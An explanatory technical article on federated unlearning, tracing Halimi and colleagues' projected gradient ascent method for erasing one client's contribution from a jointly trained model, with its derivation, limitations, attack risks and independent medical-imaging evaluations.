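# Nathalie Baracaldo and federated unlearning: erasing a client's contribution from a trained model

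## Why removing one participant from a jointly trained model is hard

Federated unlearning is the removal of one participant's influence from a machine learning model that several parties have trained together without pooling their data. In *Federated Unlearning*, Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022) illustrated the need for it with a group of hospitals that jointly train a model to detect tumours. The privacy rules in one hospital's country then change, and that hospital has to withdraw. It can stop taking part and delete its files, but the detector the other hospitals still use has already learned from its patients' data. The others could train a new detector without that hospital, but they would have to repeat all the work. Halimi and colleagues proposed a method that takes less work than retraining.

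Anisa Halimi, Swanand Kadhe, Ambrish Rawat and Nathalie Baracaldo, all of IBM Research, wrote the paper, with Halimi and Kadhe contributing equally. Baracaldo earned a doctorate in information science at the University of Pittsburgh in 2016 before joining IBM, according to the university's *Dean’s Spotlight Lecture Series Welcomes Back IS Alumna* (2023), and led the team that designed IBM's federated learning software. IBM Research's undated staff listing, *People*, lists her as Manager of AI Security and Privacy Solutions and Senior Research Scientist.

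The work exists in two versions, which differ in both algorithm and experiments. The short version, dated 12 July 2022, was submitted to UpML, a workshop on updating models after training, held on 23 July 2022 alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. The workshop asked for four pages of main content and promised a lightweight review and no formal proceedings, according to the call for papers in UpML 2022's *Program (tentative)* (2022), so the short version is best read as an early report of an idea. The expanded version followed on 20 October 2023.

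### How a federation trains a model

In federated learning the data holders, or clients, keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. The standard scheme is federated averaging (FedAvg), which runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server sends every participating client the current global model, a long list of numbers $w_t$. Client $k$ trains that model for a while on its own data and arrives at a local model $w_t^k$, which it sends back. The server then averages the local models, giving each a weight in proportion to the client's share of the data:

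$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_t^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total across all clients. The next round starts from this average, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough.

Halimi and colleagues assume cross-silo federated learning, in which a few organisations, such as hospitals, each hold a lot of data and take part in every round. Federated learning on phones involves a huge number of clients that each hold little data and join only occasional rounds. In the cross-silo setting, a hospital that wants to leave can still be reached and can do some of the work of removing its contribution. But removal is also harder because the hospital has influenced every round of training.

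### What stays behind when the files are gone

A jointly trained model can retain information about a client's data even if the client never shared that data. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning*, trained image classifiers for 100 rounds with and without one particular client. On a bird-identification dataset, with similar data at every client, the model trained with that client scored 70.7% on ordinary test images and 99.5% on the client's own training images. The model trained without it scored 69.4% and 68.0%. Including the client barely changed test accuracy, but the model came close to memorising the client's images.

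In the same survey, Romandini and colleagues tested whether a client's trace fades by itself after the client leaves. They simulated 500 clients, with 4% taking part in each round, and had one client leave at round 50. When the clients' data were similar, the model still did better on the departed client's training data at round 100 than a model that had never trained on it. When the data differed strongly between clients, the gap closed within a few rounds. Waiting therefore sometimes works, but a federation has trouble knowing in advance whether it will, because its members cannot look at each other's data. The simulated client had also joined only about two rounds on average before leaving, whereas a hospital in a cross-silo federation would have joined all 50.

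The law may not require this trace to be removed. The 2022 version interprets the right to be forgotten, granted by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as requiring whoever stores the data to delete it and the data's effect on any trained model to be removed. The regulation refers to erasing "personal data", and it gives the right to the individual the data describe, so in the tumour example the right belongs to the patients, not the hospital.

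European authorities have since considered whether models hold personal data, and they partly disagree. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that large language models store no personal data, so an erasure request can reach a system's inputs and outputs but not the model. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national authorities, was stricter in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant, which authorities must judge case by case. The Board lists erasure of the model itself among the orders an authority may give when a developer trained on data unlawfully. This gives the two-part reading some support, though the Board does not adopt it. If the tumour detector revealed nothing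 about individual patients, it would fall outside the regulation.

### Why subtraction fails

The averaging formula seems to offer an easy repair. If the model is a sum of contributions, the server could take out the ones it no longer wants. Write $p_k$ for client $k$'s weight $n_k/n$, and $\Delta_k(w)$ for the change that client $k$'s local training makes when it starts from model $w$. After $T$ rounds the global model is

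$$w_T = w_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_k p_k\, \Delta_k(w_t)$$

Suppose client $u$ wants to leave. Subtracting its last update removes a single term, $p_u\Delta_u(w_{T-1})$, and leaves its contributions to all the earlier rounds in place. Subtracting every update that $u$ ever sent looks more thorough. But what remains is still a sum of terms $\Delta_k(w_t)$, the changes that the other clients made when they started from models $u$ had helped to shape. Had $u$ never taken part, the others would have started from different models and sent different updates:

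$$w'_T = w_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_{k \neq u} p'_k\, \Delta_k(w'_t)$$

where $p'_k$ is client $k$'s share of the data without $u$. The two histories have only the starting point $w_0$ in common. From the second round on, $w_t$ and $w'_t$ differ, and each round builds on the difference left by the one before. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, named this the forward coupling of information in the updates.

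If the server rolls back to the last global model that $u$ had not influenced, it loses the training from every later round. In a cross-silo federation where $u$ has been present from the first round, that model is $w_0$, so rolling back means starting again.

### What counts as having forgotten

Training a new model from scratch without the target client, the one that leaves, is the standard against which researchers judge everything else. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, distinguish exact unlearning, which guarantees the result that retraining would have given, from approximate unlearning, which gives up the guarantee to save time and computation. Training involves chance, in the order of the examples for instance, so two honest retrainings rarely produce the same numbers. Formal definitions therefore compare probability distributions. Romandini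 and colleagues write the condition for approximate unlearning as

$$KL\big(g(w^{\bar{u}}),\, g(w^{r})\big) < \varepsilon$$

in which $w^{\bar{u}}$ is the unlearned model, $w^{r}$ the retrained one, and $g$ any function that an attacker might use to read information about the forgotten data out of a model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions lie. Exact unlearning requires it to be zero. Exactness need not mean naive retraining, and Tao, Wang and colleagues have since designed a framework for federated learning that aims to be provably exact while keeping communication low.

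Approximate methods for neural networks seldom come with a proven $\varepsilon$. Their designers instead compare a few behaviours of the unlearned model with those of the retrained model, most often using a backdoor test or a membership inference attack. In a backdoor test, the target client adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of its training images and gives them a wrong label, so the model learns to associate the pattern with that label. No other client's data contain the trigger, so if it still produces the wrong label after unlearning, the model retains some of the target client's contribution. A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to predict whether a given example was in its training data. After successful unlearning, the attack should be no more accurate on the target client's examples than it is against the retrained model.

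The score on either test has to be compared with the retrained model's, since even a clean model will not score zero. Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to label trucks that carried a trigger as cars. A model retrained without the attacker still made this mistake on 7.0% of the images with the trigger, because its overall accuracy was only about 80%.

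### Two earlier designs

By 2022, some methods could already remove a client faster than retraining. Halimi and colleagues compared their method with two of these, both of which rely on updates the server has stored.

Liu and colleagues built FedEraser, which replays the training history in a corrected form. During ordinary training the server saves every client's update at regular intervals, say every second round. When a client asks to leave, the server goes back to the initial model and works through the saved rounds in order, using only the retained clients, the ones that stay. The first saved round needs no correction, because the initial model owes nothing to the target client. In each later round, the retained clients train briefly from the cleaned model as it then stands. The server takes the direction of the change from this fresh update $\widehat{U}$ and the size of the change from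 the stored one $U$:

$$\widetilde{U} = \|U\|\,\frac{\widehat{U}}{\|\widehat{U}\|}$$

The method averages these corrected updates over the retained clients, adds the result to the cleaned model and moves to the next round. Each correction replaces the old direction, because it came from a model the target client had shaped, but keeps the old step length, on the assumption that it is still a fair guide to how far to go. A short burst of training is enough to find the new direction. Keeping every second round halves the number of rounds, and doing half the usual local training halves the work in each, so the expected speed-up over retraining is fourfold. However, the method is still a shortened form of retraining, and all the retained clients have to take part again.

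Wu and colleagues' method requires nothing from the clients. The server subtracts everything the target client contributed, which damages the model, and then repairs it by knowledge distillation, a technique in which one model is trained to reproduce another's outputs. The server runs the original global model on its own unlabelled images, records the probabilities it assigns to each class, and trains the damaged model to match them. Wu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs (GTSRB), with the target client planting a backdoor each time. Each cell below gives clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary test images) and then backdoor accuracy (the share of marked images that received the planted label), both in per cent.

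| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.0 / 99.7 | 80.8 / 99.4 | 93.0 / 100 |
| After subtraction | 52.2 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 | 3.9 / 0 |
| After distillation | 97.7 / 0 | 78.8 / 6.4 | 92.1 / 0 |
| Retrained from scratch | 98.2 / 0 | 79.5 / 7.0 | 92.7 / 0 |

The row for subtraction shows the effect of forward coupling. On CIFAR-10, subtraction left accuracy at 10.0%, which is chance level with ten classes. The server had in effect destroyed the model, so the zero beside that figure is little evidence of selective forgetting. Distillation then brought accuracy to within a percentage point of retraining on all three datasets, and the backdoor did not return.

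That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the teacher still contains the target client's influence. Wu and colleagues argue that the backdoor does not pass to the student because the server's images never trigger it. This is plausible, but it also means that a backdoor is easy to remove this way. Whatever the teacher learned from the target client's ordinary images affects its answers on all images, and the student learns from those answers. The method also needs a server with suitable data of its own, and Wu and colleagues gave theirs as many images as a client held. For tumour scans, hospitals may have chosen federated learning precisely because they could not assemble such a pool.

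### The cost of keeping the updates

For a small federation, storage is the less serious objection to both designs, though it is the more obvious one. Ten hospitals training a model of ten million parameters for 100 rounds, and saving every second round, would fill about 20 gigabytes. A model a thousand times larger would need about 20 terabytes, which would make storage a serious problem.

Storing client updates creates a privacy risk, whatever their size. Romandini and colleagues point to research showing that model updates can leak information about the data used to compute them. In ordinary federated learning, the server can discard each update after averaging it. A server that may later have to remove a client must keep the updates and record which client sent each one. It must do this for every client, because nobody can know in advance who will leave. This also conflicts with cryptographic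 aggregation, a common safeguard that lets the server learn the combined update without seeing any single client's part. Wu and colleagues' method needs the individual update history of the client being removed, while FedEraser can ignore that client's updates but needs the stored history of all the others.

Halimi and colleagues wanted a method that needed neither the archive nor any training data at the server. It starts at the departing client, which still holds its data, and ends with a few rounds of ordinary training among the remaining clients.

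## How the method erases a client, step by step

Training a model means lowering its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the data. Halimi and colleagues reverse this process at the client that wants to leave. Let $F_u(w)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $w$ on the data of that client, $u$. Ordinary training repeats the step $w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla F_u(w)$, where the gradient $\nabla F_u$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$ sets the step size. Replacing the minus with a plus gives gradient ascent, which makes the model steadily worse on that client's data.

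On its own, gradient ascent soon ruins the model. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which for a single image equals $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. This loss is never below zero but has no upper limit. It is 2.3 when $q$ is one in ten, 6.9 when $q$ is one in a thousand and 13.8 when $q$ is one in a million, so ascent never reaches a maximum. The steps don't get smaller either, because the gradient for the correct label's score is proportional to $1-q$, which shrinks towards zero in ordinary training but grows towards one during ascent. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Empirical Study of Federated Unlearning* that after several steps the result may be an arbitrary model that resembles a random one. Such a model has lost what it learned from all the clients, including those it was meant to remember.

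Halimi and colleagues therefore let the loss rise only inside a fixed region:

$$\max_{w}\; F_u(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w - w_{\text{ref}}\|_2 \le \delta$$

The bars stand for straight-line distance over all the model's parameters. The region is a ball of radius $\delta$ around a reference model $w_{\text{ref}}$ that should work well for the retained clients. The target client searches this ball for a model that does badly on the client's own data, then sends that model to the server so the retained clients can repair it.

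### The reference model

Halimi and colleagues centre the ball on the average of the retained clients' last local models. Nobody has to collect those models, because the target client can work out their average by itself. Write $w_T$ for the final global model and $w_u$ for the local model that the target client sent in the last round. If all $N$ clients count equally, the server computed

$$w_T = \frac{1}{N}\Big(w_u + \sum_{k \neq u} w_k\Big)$$

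Multiplying by $N$, subtracting $w_u$ and dividing by the number of remaining clients gives

$$w_{\text{ref}} = \frac{N w_T - w_u}{N-1} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\neq u} w_k$$

The client needs only the global model, its own last local model and the number of clients. It never sees another client's individual model, except in a federation of two, where the formula returns the other client's model exactly.

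This short form is correct only when every client has the same weight. With weights in proportion to data, and a share $p_u$ for the target client, the reference model becomes

$$w_{\text{ref}} = \frac{w_T - p_u w_u}{1 - p_u}$$

Setting $p_u = 1/N$ gives the short form. When clients have unequal weights, the short form can leave much of the target client's model in the reference. Suppose five clients train a model and the target client holds half the data. The short form then returns a mixture of 37.5% the target client's model and 62.5% the average of the others. The code that Halimi and colleagues released weights all clients equally, so the short form is correct there.

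### Climbing and pulling back

Within the ball, the client works through its data in batches. For each batch $b$ it takes one step uphill and then applies a projection $P$, which returns the model to the ball if the step has carried it outside:

$$w \leftarrow P\big(w + \eta_u \nabla F_u(w; b)\big), \qquad P(v) = w_{\text{ref}} + \delta\,\frac{v - w_{\text{ref}}}{\|v - w_{\text{ref}}\|_2} \;\text{ if } \|v - w_{\text{ref}}\|_2 > \delta$$

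A point already inside the ball stays where it is. The paper calls this projected gradient descent, since raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. Later papers mostly use the more literal name, projected gradient ascent, or PGA.

For example, suppose five equally weighted clients have trained a two-parameter global model $w_T = (1.2, 0.2)$, and the target client's last local model was $w_u = (2, 1)$. Then $5w_T - w_u = (6,1) - (2,1) = (4,0)$, and dividing by four gives $w_{\text{ref}} = (1, 0)$. Suppose the radius is 0.5 and a step uphill takes the model to $(1.6, 0.8)$. The model then differs from the reference by $(0.6, 0.8)$, a distance of 1, which is twice the radius. The projection keeps the direction from the reference and halves the distance, moving the model to $(1.3, 0.4)$.

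Real models have too many parameters for anyone to choose a radius by eye. Halimi and colleagues set $\delta$ to a third of the average distance from the reference model to ten randomly initialised models. A model in the ball is then at least about twice as far from a typical random model as from the reference. They also clipped gradients to a maximum length of 5 and let the client make at most five passes over its data in batches of 1,024. If MNIST's 60,000 training images were split evenly among ten clients, this would allow roughly thirty steps.

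In *Federated Unlearning Made Practical*, Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) object that the radius and the clipping threshold require extensive tuning. Their alternative uses neither. The departing client trains normally for one last round, and the server or the client reverses the sign of the resulting update and scales it before adding it to the global model. The gradients cannot grow out of control, because the client is lowering its loss as usual. But the scaling factor needs tuning, since too large a reversed update also damages the model.

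### One model through every stage

The 2022 version includes a test on MNIST with ten clients, in which the target client had planted a backdoor. The results, in per cent, show the model at each stage.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained by all ten clients | 98.78 | 92.32 |
| Reference model | 98.80 | 89.53 |
| After local unlearning | 46.01 | 0.0 |
| After one recovery round | 94.33 | 8.68 |
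| Retrained from scratch | 97.26 | 9.91 |

The reference model averages nine models from clients whose data never contained the trigger, and yet the trigger still works on nearly nine images in ten. Each of those clients began the last round from a global model that already had the backdoor. It then trained on clean images, which gave the model no reason to stop responding to a pattern they did not contain. Rearranging the formula shows how little the subtraction achieves:

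$$w_{\text{ref}} = w_T + \frac{w_T - w_u}{N-1}$$

With ten clients, the distance from the global model to the reference model is only a ninth of the distance between $w_T$ and $w_u$. *Vertical Federated Unlearning via Backdoor Certification* (2024) adapts the method to parties that hold different features of the same records. It also treats the average as a guide for the search that does not inherently protect against backdoors.

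Gradient ascent is the step that erases the client's contribution. It reduced backdoor accuracy to zero, but the model also lost more than half its clean accuracy. Halimi and colleagues write that staying within the ball ensures the model keeps its performance for the other clients. The 46.01% result contradicts this if the ball alone is meant to preserve performance. Two models can be close together in parameter space and behave very differently. Still, the ball seems to preserve enough of the model for a quick repair.

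The backdoor accuracy of zero is also lower than it should be. A model never trained on the trigger still gave the planted label to 9.91% of the marked images, probably because about a tenth of them actually showed that digit. If so, the locally unlearned model had stopped recognising even real examples of that digit. Recovery training repaired the general damage and raised backdoor accuracy close to the retrained model's.

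Recovery is ordinary federated averaging that starts from the locally unlearned model and leaves out the target client. In the 2022 test, each retained client made only 25 updates per round, each on 128 images, which covers about half of a client's data if MNIST is split evenly. Retraining from scratch needed more than five rounds to match the result of one round of recovery. After that one round, clean accuracy was still about three percentage points below that of the fully retrained model.

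The table does not settle whether the objective is the right one. Raising the loss as far as the ball allows pushes the model towards wrong answers on the target client's data, whereas a model retrained without that client would usually get many of them right, because other clients hold similar data. Nothing in the objective measures the distance to that retrained model, so the method relies on the radius, the stopping point and the recovery rounds to bring the model close to it. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) calls such methods heuristic and points out that forcing a model to mispredict does not guarantee that it has lost what it memorised. A planted backdoor is a favourable case for the method because the retained clients' data do not support the wrong label, so ascent and retraining both make the model less likely to predict it.

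### How the 2022 and 2023 algorithms differ

In the 2022 algorithm, which Nguyen and colleagues reprint, ascent starts from $w_u$, the client's own last model. The client sets aside some of its data for validation and stops as soon as the model's accuracy on that data falls below a threshold, which was 12% in the MNIST test. Guessing among ten digits gives about 10%, so the client stops when the model is barely better than chance on its data. The 12% threshold does not carry over to other tasks. A tumour detector with two possible answers would score around 50% by guessing on balanced data, so pushing it down to 12% would train it to pick the wrong answer most of the time.

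The expanded 2023 version starts from $w_{\text{ref}}$ instead and drops the accuracy test. After each step, the client compares the distance between the current model and $w_u$ with a threshold $\tau$. Halimi and colleagues chose $\tau$ by trying values between 2 and 6. A real federation would need some way to score those trials without a retrained model for comparison.

Under the 2023 rule as printed, the client stops when the distance to $w_u$ falls *below* $\tau$, which is odd for a procedure meant to move away from what the client had learned. If the reference model already lies within $\tau$ of $w_u$, the client will probably stop after a single step. If it lies further off and ascent increases the distance, the condition never holds and the client runs all five passes. Stopping once the distance *exceeds* $\tau$ would make more sense, and a reversed inequality sign is the simplest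 explanation. However, *Vertical Federated Unlearning via Backdoor Certification* has the inequality in the same direction in both its text and its pseudocode.

The helper functions in the code from Halimi and colleagues measure distances but contain no stopping rule, so they do not settle the direction. They matter for reproducing the method because the distance function returns the *squared* distance. If the experiments used it for the threshold, values of 2 to 6 correspond to ordinary distances of about 1.4 to 2.4. If they also used it for the radius, a third of the squared distance corresponds to about 58% of the ordinary distance, so the ball would be considerably larger than the paper describes.

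### What the method takes for granted

The target client has to be present and still hold its data. *DRAUN* (2025), a study of attacks on federated unlearning, says the server usually makes sure the client stays active, because all the unlearning happens on the data the client wants erased. A hospital that immediately deletes its records to comply with a new privacy rule can no longer run gradient ascent on them. It would have to unlearn before deleting them, and the rule might not allow that final use of the records.

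Khalil (2025), in *NoT Federated Unlearning via Weight Negation*, also notes that the client's data may be gone or off limits, and avoids the problem by having the server multiply part of the global model's parameters by −1. The retained clients then repair the damage. As Mora and colleagues point out, this gives the same starting point for repair whichever client has left. Avoiding the client's data therefore removes the only step specific to that client.

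The client must also have kept its last local model, and that model must have gone into the final average. Mora and colleagues consider both requirements drawbacks of the method, though they are easier to meet in a cross-silo federation. If the client missed the last round, the formula subtracts a model that was never in the average. Losing the saved model is probably less serious, because the client could centre the ball on the global model, which is close to the reference in a sizeable federation, and rely on gradient ascent for the remaining erasure.

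The method handles one departure at a time. If two hospitals leave together, each one's reference model still includes the other's contribution, and neither can raise the loss on data it does not have. They could leave in turn, but the second hospital would have to wait, and the federation would have to decide whether that hospital takes part in the recovery training after the first one leaves. If it does, the model trains on its data again just before it withdraws.

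Finally, the retained clients have to agree to further rounds of training. Halimi and colleagues acknowledge that these clients have no incentive to help, and present the little work required as the reason to take part. If they refuse, the federation is left with the locally unlearned model, which misclassified more than half the digits in the MNIST test. The federation could keep using the old model in the meantime, but that model still contains the target client's influence.

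### Dishonest requests and leaks

The server cannot inspect the target client's data, so it cannot check that the client performed gradient ascent on them. This is a greater risk than in an ordinary round, because the departing client's model becomes the starting point for everyone instead of counting for, say, a tenth of the average in a federation of ten. A server that had kept the client's last local model could compute $w_{\text{ref}}$ itself and reject any model outside the ball. That would limit how far a dishonest client could move the model, though not in which direction. Although its tests use backdoors, the method is a poor defence against real attackers, because someone who planted a backdoor on purpose would have little reason to help remove it.

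A client can also prepare a harmful unlearning request during training. In *Badfu*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a client that trains on some examples that plant a backdoor and others that mask it. The model behaves normally at first. Forgetting the masking examples at the client's request then activates the backdoor. Halimi and colleagues' method removes all of a client's data at once, so a lone client could not carry out this attack, but two cooperating clients might divide the two sets of examples between them. Defences are starting to appear. Ng and colleagues list one, robustFU, which generates conflicting examples and reweights clients' updates to resist hostile unlearning requests.

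An honest unlearning request can expose the data the client wants erased, because anyone who can compare the model before and after unlearning has a clue to the data behind the change. Ju, Fan and colleagues (2025) show in *DRAGD* that a curious server that follows the protocol can reconstruct erased examples from the differences between gradients from before and after unlearning. They study a client that removes part of its data and keeps training on the rest, so the result does not transfer directly to a client that leaves altogether. But the 2023 algorithm also makes a comparison possible. A server that kept the client's last local model can work out both the reference model and the locally unlearned model, which differ only through steps computed on the data the client wants erased.

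Retained clients may also exploit the unlearning process. In *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage*, Sheng, Bao and colleagues (2026) consider a client that resents the disruption and extra work when another client leaves. Their simulated attacker uses information leaked during unlearning to reconstruct the departed client's data locally. It can then hinder the forgetting or make the shared model perform worse specifically on those data. In Halimi and colleagues' method, every retained client receives the locally unlearned model at the start of recovery training and can compare it with the global model it received in an earlier round.

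## What the authors' tests and later independent tests found

In the July 2022 version, Halimi and colleagues tested the method only on MNIST. The expanded October 2023 version added CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters. They split each dataset equally among five or ten clients. They altered 66% of the target client's images when there were five clients and 80% when there were ten, so that the model would learn something from this client that it couldn't learn from the others.

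For the backdoor test, Halimi and colleagues stamped a 3×3-pixel pattern on the images and changed the labels to "9" for digits, "t" for letters and "truck" for photographs. For the flipping test, they mirrored the images left to right and kept the correct labels. A model trained only on ordinary handwriting should classify mirrored characters poorly, so accuracy on mirrored test images indicates how much of the target client's influence remains. They left CIFAR-10 out of the flipping test because this doesn't work for its photographs. A model retrained without the target client still correctly classified 71.14% of the mirrored photographs, about as many as ordinary ones, presumably because a truck facing left looks much like a truck facing right.

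They measured efficacy (how well the model forgets), fidelity (clean accuracy) and efficiency (how much data the clients have to send). On MNIST with five clients, one recovery round gave 95.3% clean accuracy and 11.38% backdoor accuracy, which retraining took more than five rounds to match. In the flipping test with ten clients, one round gave 95.47% clean accuracy and 55.57% accuracy on mirrored digits, which retraining took more than ten rounds to match.

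As a second check on efficacy, Halimi and colleagues ran two membership inference attacks on the five-client models from the backdoor test. The simpler attack, from Yeom and colleagues, counts an image as training data if the model's loss on it is below the average training loss. In the other, from Shokri and colleagues, the attacker normally trains "shadow" models that imitate the target and learns from them how outputs differ between training data and unseen data. Halimi and colleagues instead used the original federated model as the shadow. Both attacks flagged about as many of the target client's images after unlearning as after retraining, and far fewer than before unlearning.

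This adds less to the backdoor result than it seems to, because two thirds of the target client's images carried the trigger and a wrong label. Once a model has lost the backdoor, its loss on those images is high, so the loss-based attack will classify them as unseen even if the model retains information about the client's other images. The score also counts only how many of the target client's images the attack classifies as training data. A model with an abnormally high loss on the erased images would therefore get a perfect score, even though an attacker could use that abnormality to identify which images the client had erased.

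### How large the savings are

The 2023 version reports a headline communication saving of "5× to 24×". This range seems to combine the best result from each test, since the text reports savings of up to 24 times for backdoors and up to 5.8 times for flipping. The savings in the worked MNIST examples fall below this range. These examples start with five clients and count the data that clients upload before the model reaches 98.13% clean accuracy.

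These figures can be converted into rounds. The MNIST network has 1,663,370 parameters, or about 6.65 MB at four bytes each, so four retained clients upload about 26.6 MB per round.

| MNIST test | Unlearning | Retraining | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 167 MB, about 6 rounds | 453 MB, about 17 rounds | 2.7 times |
| Flipping | 566 MB, about 21 rounds | 1,039 MB, about 39 rounds | 1.8 times |

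The retraining figures correspond to almost exactly whole numbers of rounds. Both unlearning figures exceed a whole number of rounds by roughly the size of one model, which is consistent with the target client uploading its locally unlearned model.

The two retraining runs should have taken about the same number of rounds, since in both, four clients train a model from scratch on ordinary digits, without the altered images. Yet one took 17 rounds and the other 39. Training settings may have differed. The target of 98.13% is also close to the highest accuracy this network reaches, so small fluctuations can shift when a run reaches it by ten rounds. The 2.3-fold difference between the retraining runs is as large as the reduction in rounds from unlearning, so the MNIST figures are weak evidence for any particular ratio. The claim in the 2022 version that one recovery round is enough also needs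 qualifying, since full accuracy took about six rounds in one test and 21 in the other.

### What the design leaves out

Halimi and colleagues compared gradient ascent only with retraining. They discuss FedEraser and the distillation method of Wu and colleagues but ran neither, so the results can't show whether gradient ascent works better than other alternatives to retraining. The main charts also report backdoor accuracy after one recovery round but clean accuracy after five, although separate curves show both measures round by round.

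The equal random split matters more because it gives every client nearly the same mix of images, so the retained clients can restore almost anything that gradient ascent damages. Hospitals, by contrast, differ in their patients and scanners, and a departing hospital may hold most of the examples of some condition.

The method also has no formal guarantee. Halimi and colleagues explain that certified methods mostly need convex losses, which have a single valley, while the loss of a neural network has many. In *SIFU* (2024), Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues later offered a guarantee that extends to non-convex losses. Their server keeps earlier global models and a running bound on how much each client has influenced them. When a client leaves, the server returns to the latest model on which that influence was small enough, adds random noise to mask what remains, and resumes training with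 the other clients. This requires storing past models, and removing a client with a lot of influence means returning to a much earlier one.

### Early and late departures

Nguyen and colleagues ran an early independent comparison in 2023, again with five similar clients. They put a backdoor in 90% of the target client's images and varied how long the federation trained before that client left. The method worked after long training (50 rounds on MNIST, 100 on CIFAR-10). On CIFAR-10, the model had 80.5% clean accuracy and 10.0% backdoor accuracy after recovery, compared with 79.6% and 10.1% for retraining.

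In their most useful control, the other clients continued training without any unlearning step. On MNIST, this left backdoor accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 11.6% after gradient ascent, so the ascent step caused most of the forgetting. On CIFAR-10, continued training alone reduced backdoor accuracy to 48.8%, so it can account for part of the forgetting there.

When the client left after only 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, the backdoor returned during recovery, and its accuracy climbed to almost 100%. No remaining client had the trigger, so ascent must have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend retraining in that case, which takes little compute after so few rounds.

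They also found the method 11 to 54 times faster than retraining. However, the timings seem to cover only the unlearning phase. In the fastest case, the MNIST model had a clean accuracy of 39.5% at the end of that phase, and recovering accuracy takes additional time.

### Medical images and unequal clients

The hardest independent test so far uses the kind of data that motivated the method. *Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026) compared twelve unlearning methods on sixteen medical datasets, using three random seeds. For five of the six classification datasets, Chen and Shu split the images among 20 clients with severe label skew, so that each client held mostly a few classes. The sixth, Camelyon17, has tissue images from five real hospitals. Each method made five passes over the target client's data, followed by five recovery rounds. The table shows accuracy on the retained clients' data, in per cent.

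| Dataset | Retrained | Halimi and colleagues' method | Gradient ascent without the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 60.4 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| OrganAMNIST (abdominal CT) | 76.4 | 19.5 | 6.1 |
| PathMNIST (colon tissue) | 55.3 | 20.5 | 11.7 |
| OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | 50.1 | 42.4 | 33.0 |
| Kvasir (endoscopy) | 59.4 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Camelyon17 (lymph node tissue) | 68.7 | 56.3 | 50.3 |

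The ball helps on every dataset except Kvasir, but it never helps enough. On BloodMNIST, removing one client in twenty would have reduced the federation's accuracy by more than two thirds. The 56.3% accuracy on Camelyon17 is not far above guessing, because the dataset has only two classes.

Halimi and colleagues designed the method for a few organisations and tested it on similar ones, so they didn't show that it works for 20 very different clients. But that difference doesn't explain the failure, because Chen and Shu still measured 17.8% with much milder skew on BloodMNIST, against 72.2% for retraining. Camelyon17, with its five hospitals, is also close to the example Halimi and colleagues used to introduce the problem.

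Chen and Shu's choice of stopping rule probably matters more. They used the July 2022 rule, which ends the ascent when validation accuracy falls. Accuracy is a poor stopping signal under label skew. On PathMNIST, the original model classified only 5.4% of the target client's data correctly, already below the 12% at which Halimi and colleagues stopped on MNIST. The 2023 version's distance rule remains untested in this setting.

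Chen and Shu also fixed the radius of the ball at 10. The rule of using a third of the distance to a random model would give about 7 for their smaller network, assuming the standard initialisation in PyTorch, the software they used. Both limits are very loose, because the original and retrained models were only about 0.35 apart on average on the classification tasks. A ball of either size contains a vast number of models much worse than the one the federation wants. Better tuning might therefore make the method work, if a federation could find the right settings. More recovery rounds might also help, but they would reduce the savings over retraining.

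On CT denoising, where each of ten clients was one patient, the method nearly matched retraining, with image quality on retained data of 24.98 decibels against 25.19. But the original model had scored 24.82 before any unlearning, and nine of the ten methods came within about a quarter of a decibel of retraining. Removing one patient hardly changes how a network denoises a scan, so a method can pass this test without forgetting anything.

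Chen and Shu found the same problem in most of their tasks. When the other clients' data cover what the departing client contributed, the retrained model behaves much like the original, so any method that does little harm looks successful, even one that does nothing. When they ranked the methods statistically on four of the classification datasets, only the gradient ascent methods were significantly worse than the rest, and the others were too close to put in order. They recommend testing with harder requests, such as removing a whole class or a client that alone holds a class. They didn't run Halimi and colleagues' method on those requests, so its poor scores show how much damage it does, but whether it can forget difficult material is still unknown.

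There is some evidence that Halimi and colleagues' method removes traces of whose data the model was trained on. On Kvasir-SEG, where the task is to outline polyps, a membership attack scored 0.493 against the method, and guessing would score 0.5. The attack scored 0.770 against FedRecovery, which subtracts stored updates and adds noise, and 0.705 against the reversed update of Mora and colleagues. Those two methods kept the outlines more accurate but left more evidence of whose data had been used. The advantage did not hold on a second polyp dataset, where the attack scored 0.375 against Halimi and colleagues' method. An attacker could exploit a score that far below 0.5 by reversing the attack's answers.

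### Repairing gradient ascent

*Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024; presented at the AAAI conference in 2025) also aims to make the model fail on the target client's data, but uses a different method, FedOSD. The method addresses three faults they see in gradient ascent: the loss has no upper bound, unlearning steps harm the retained clients, and recovery training moves the model back towards what it had unlearned.

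For the first, they replace the loss $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability of the correct label, with

$$-\log\left(1 - \frac{q}{2}\right)$$

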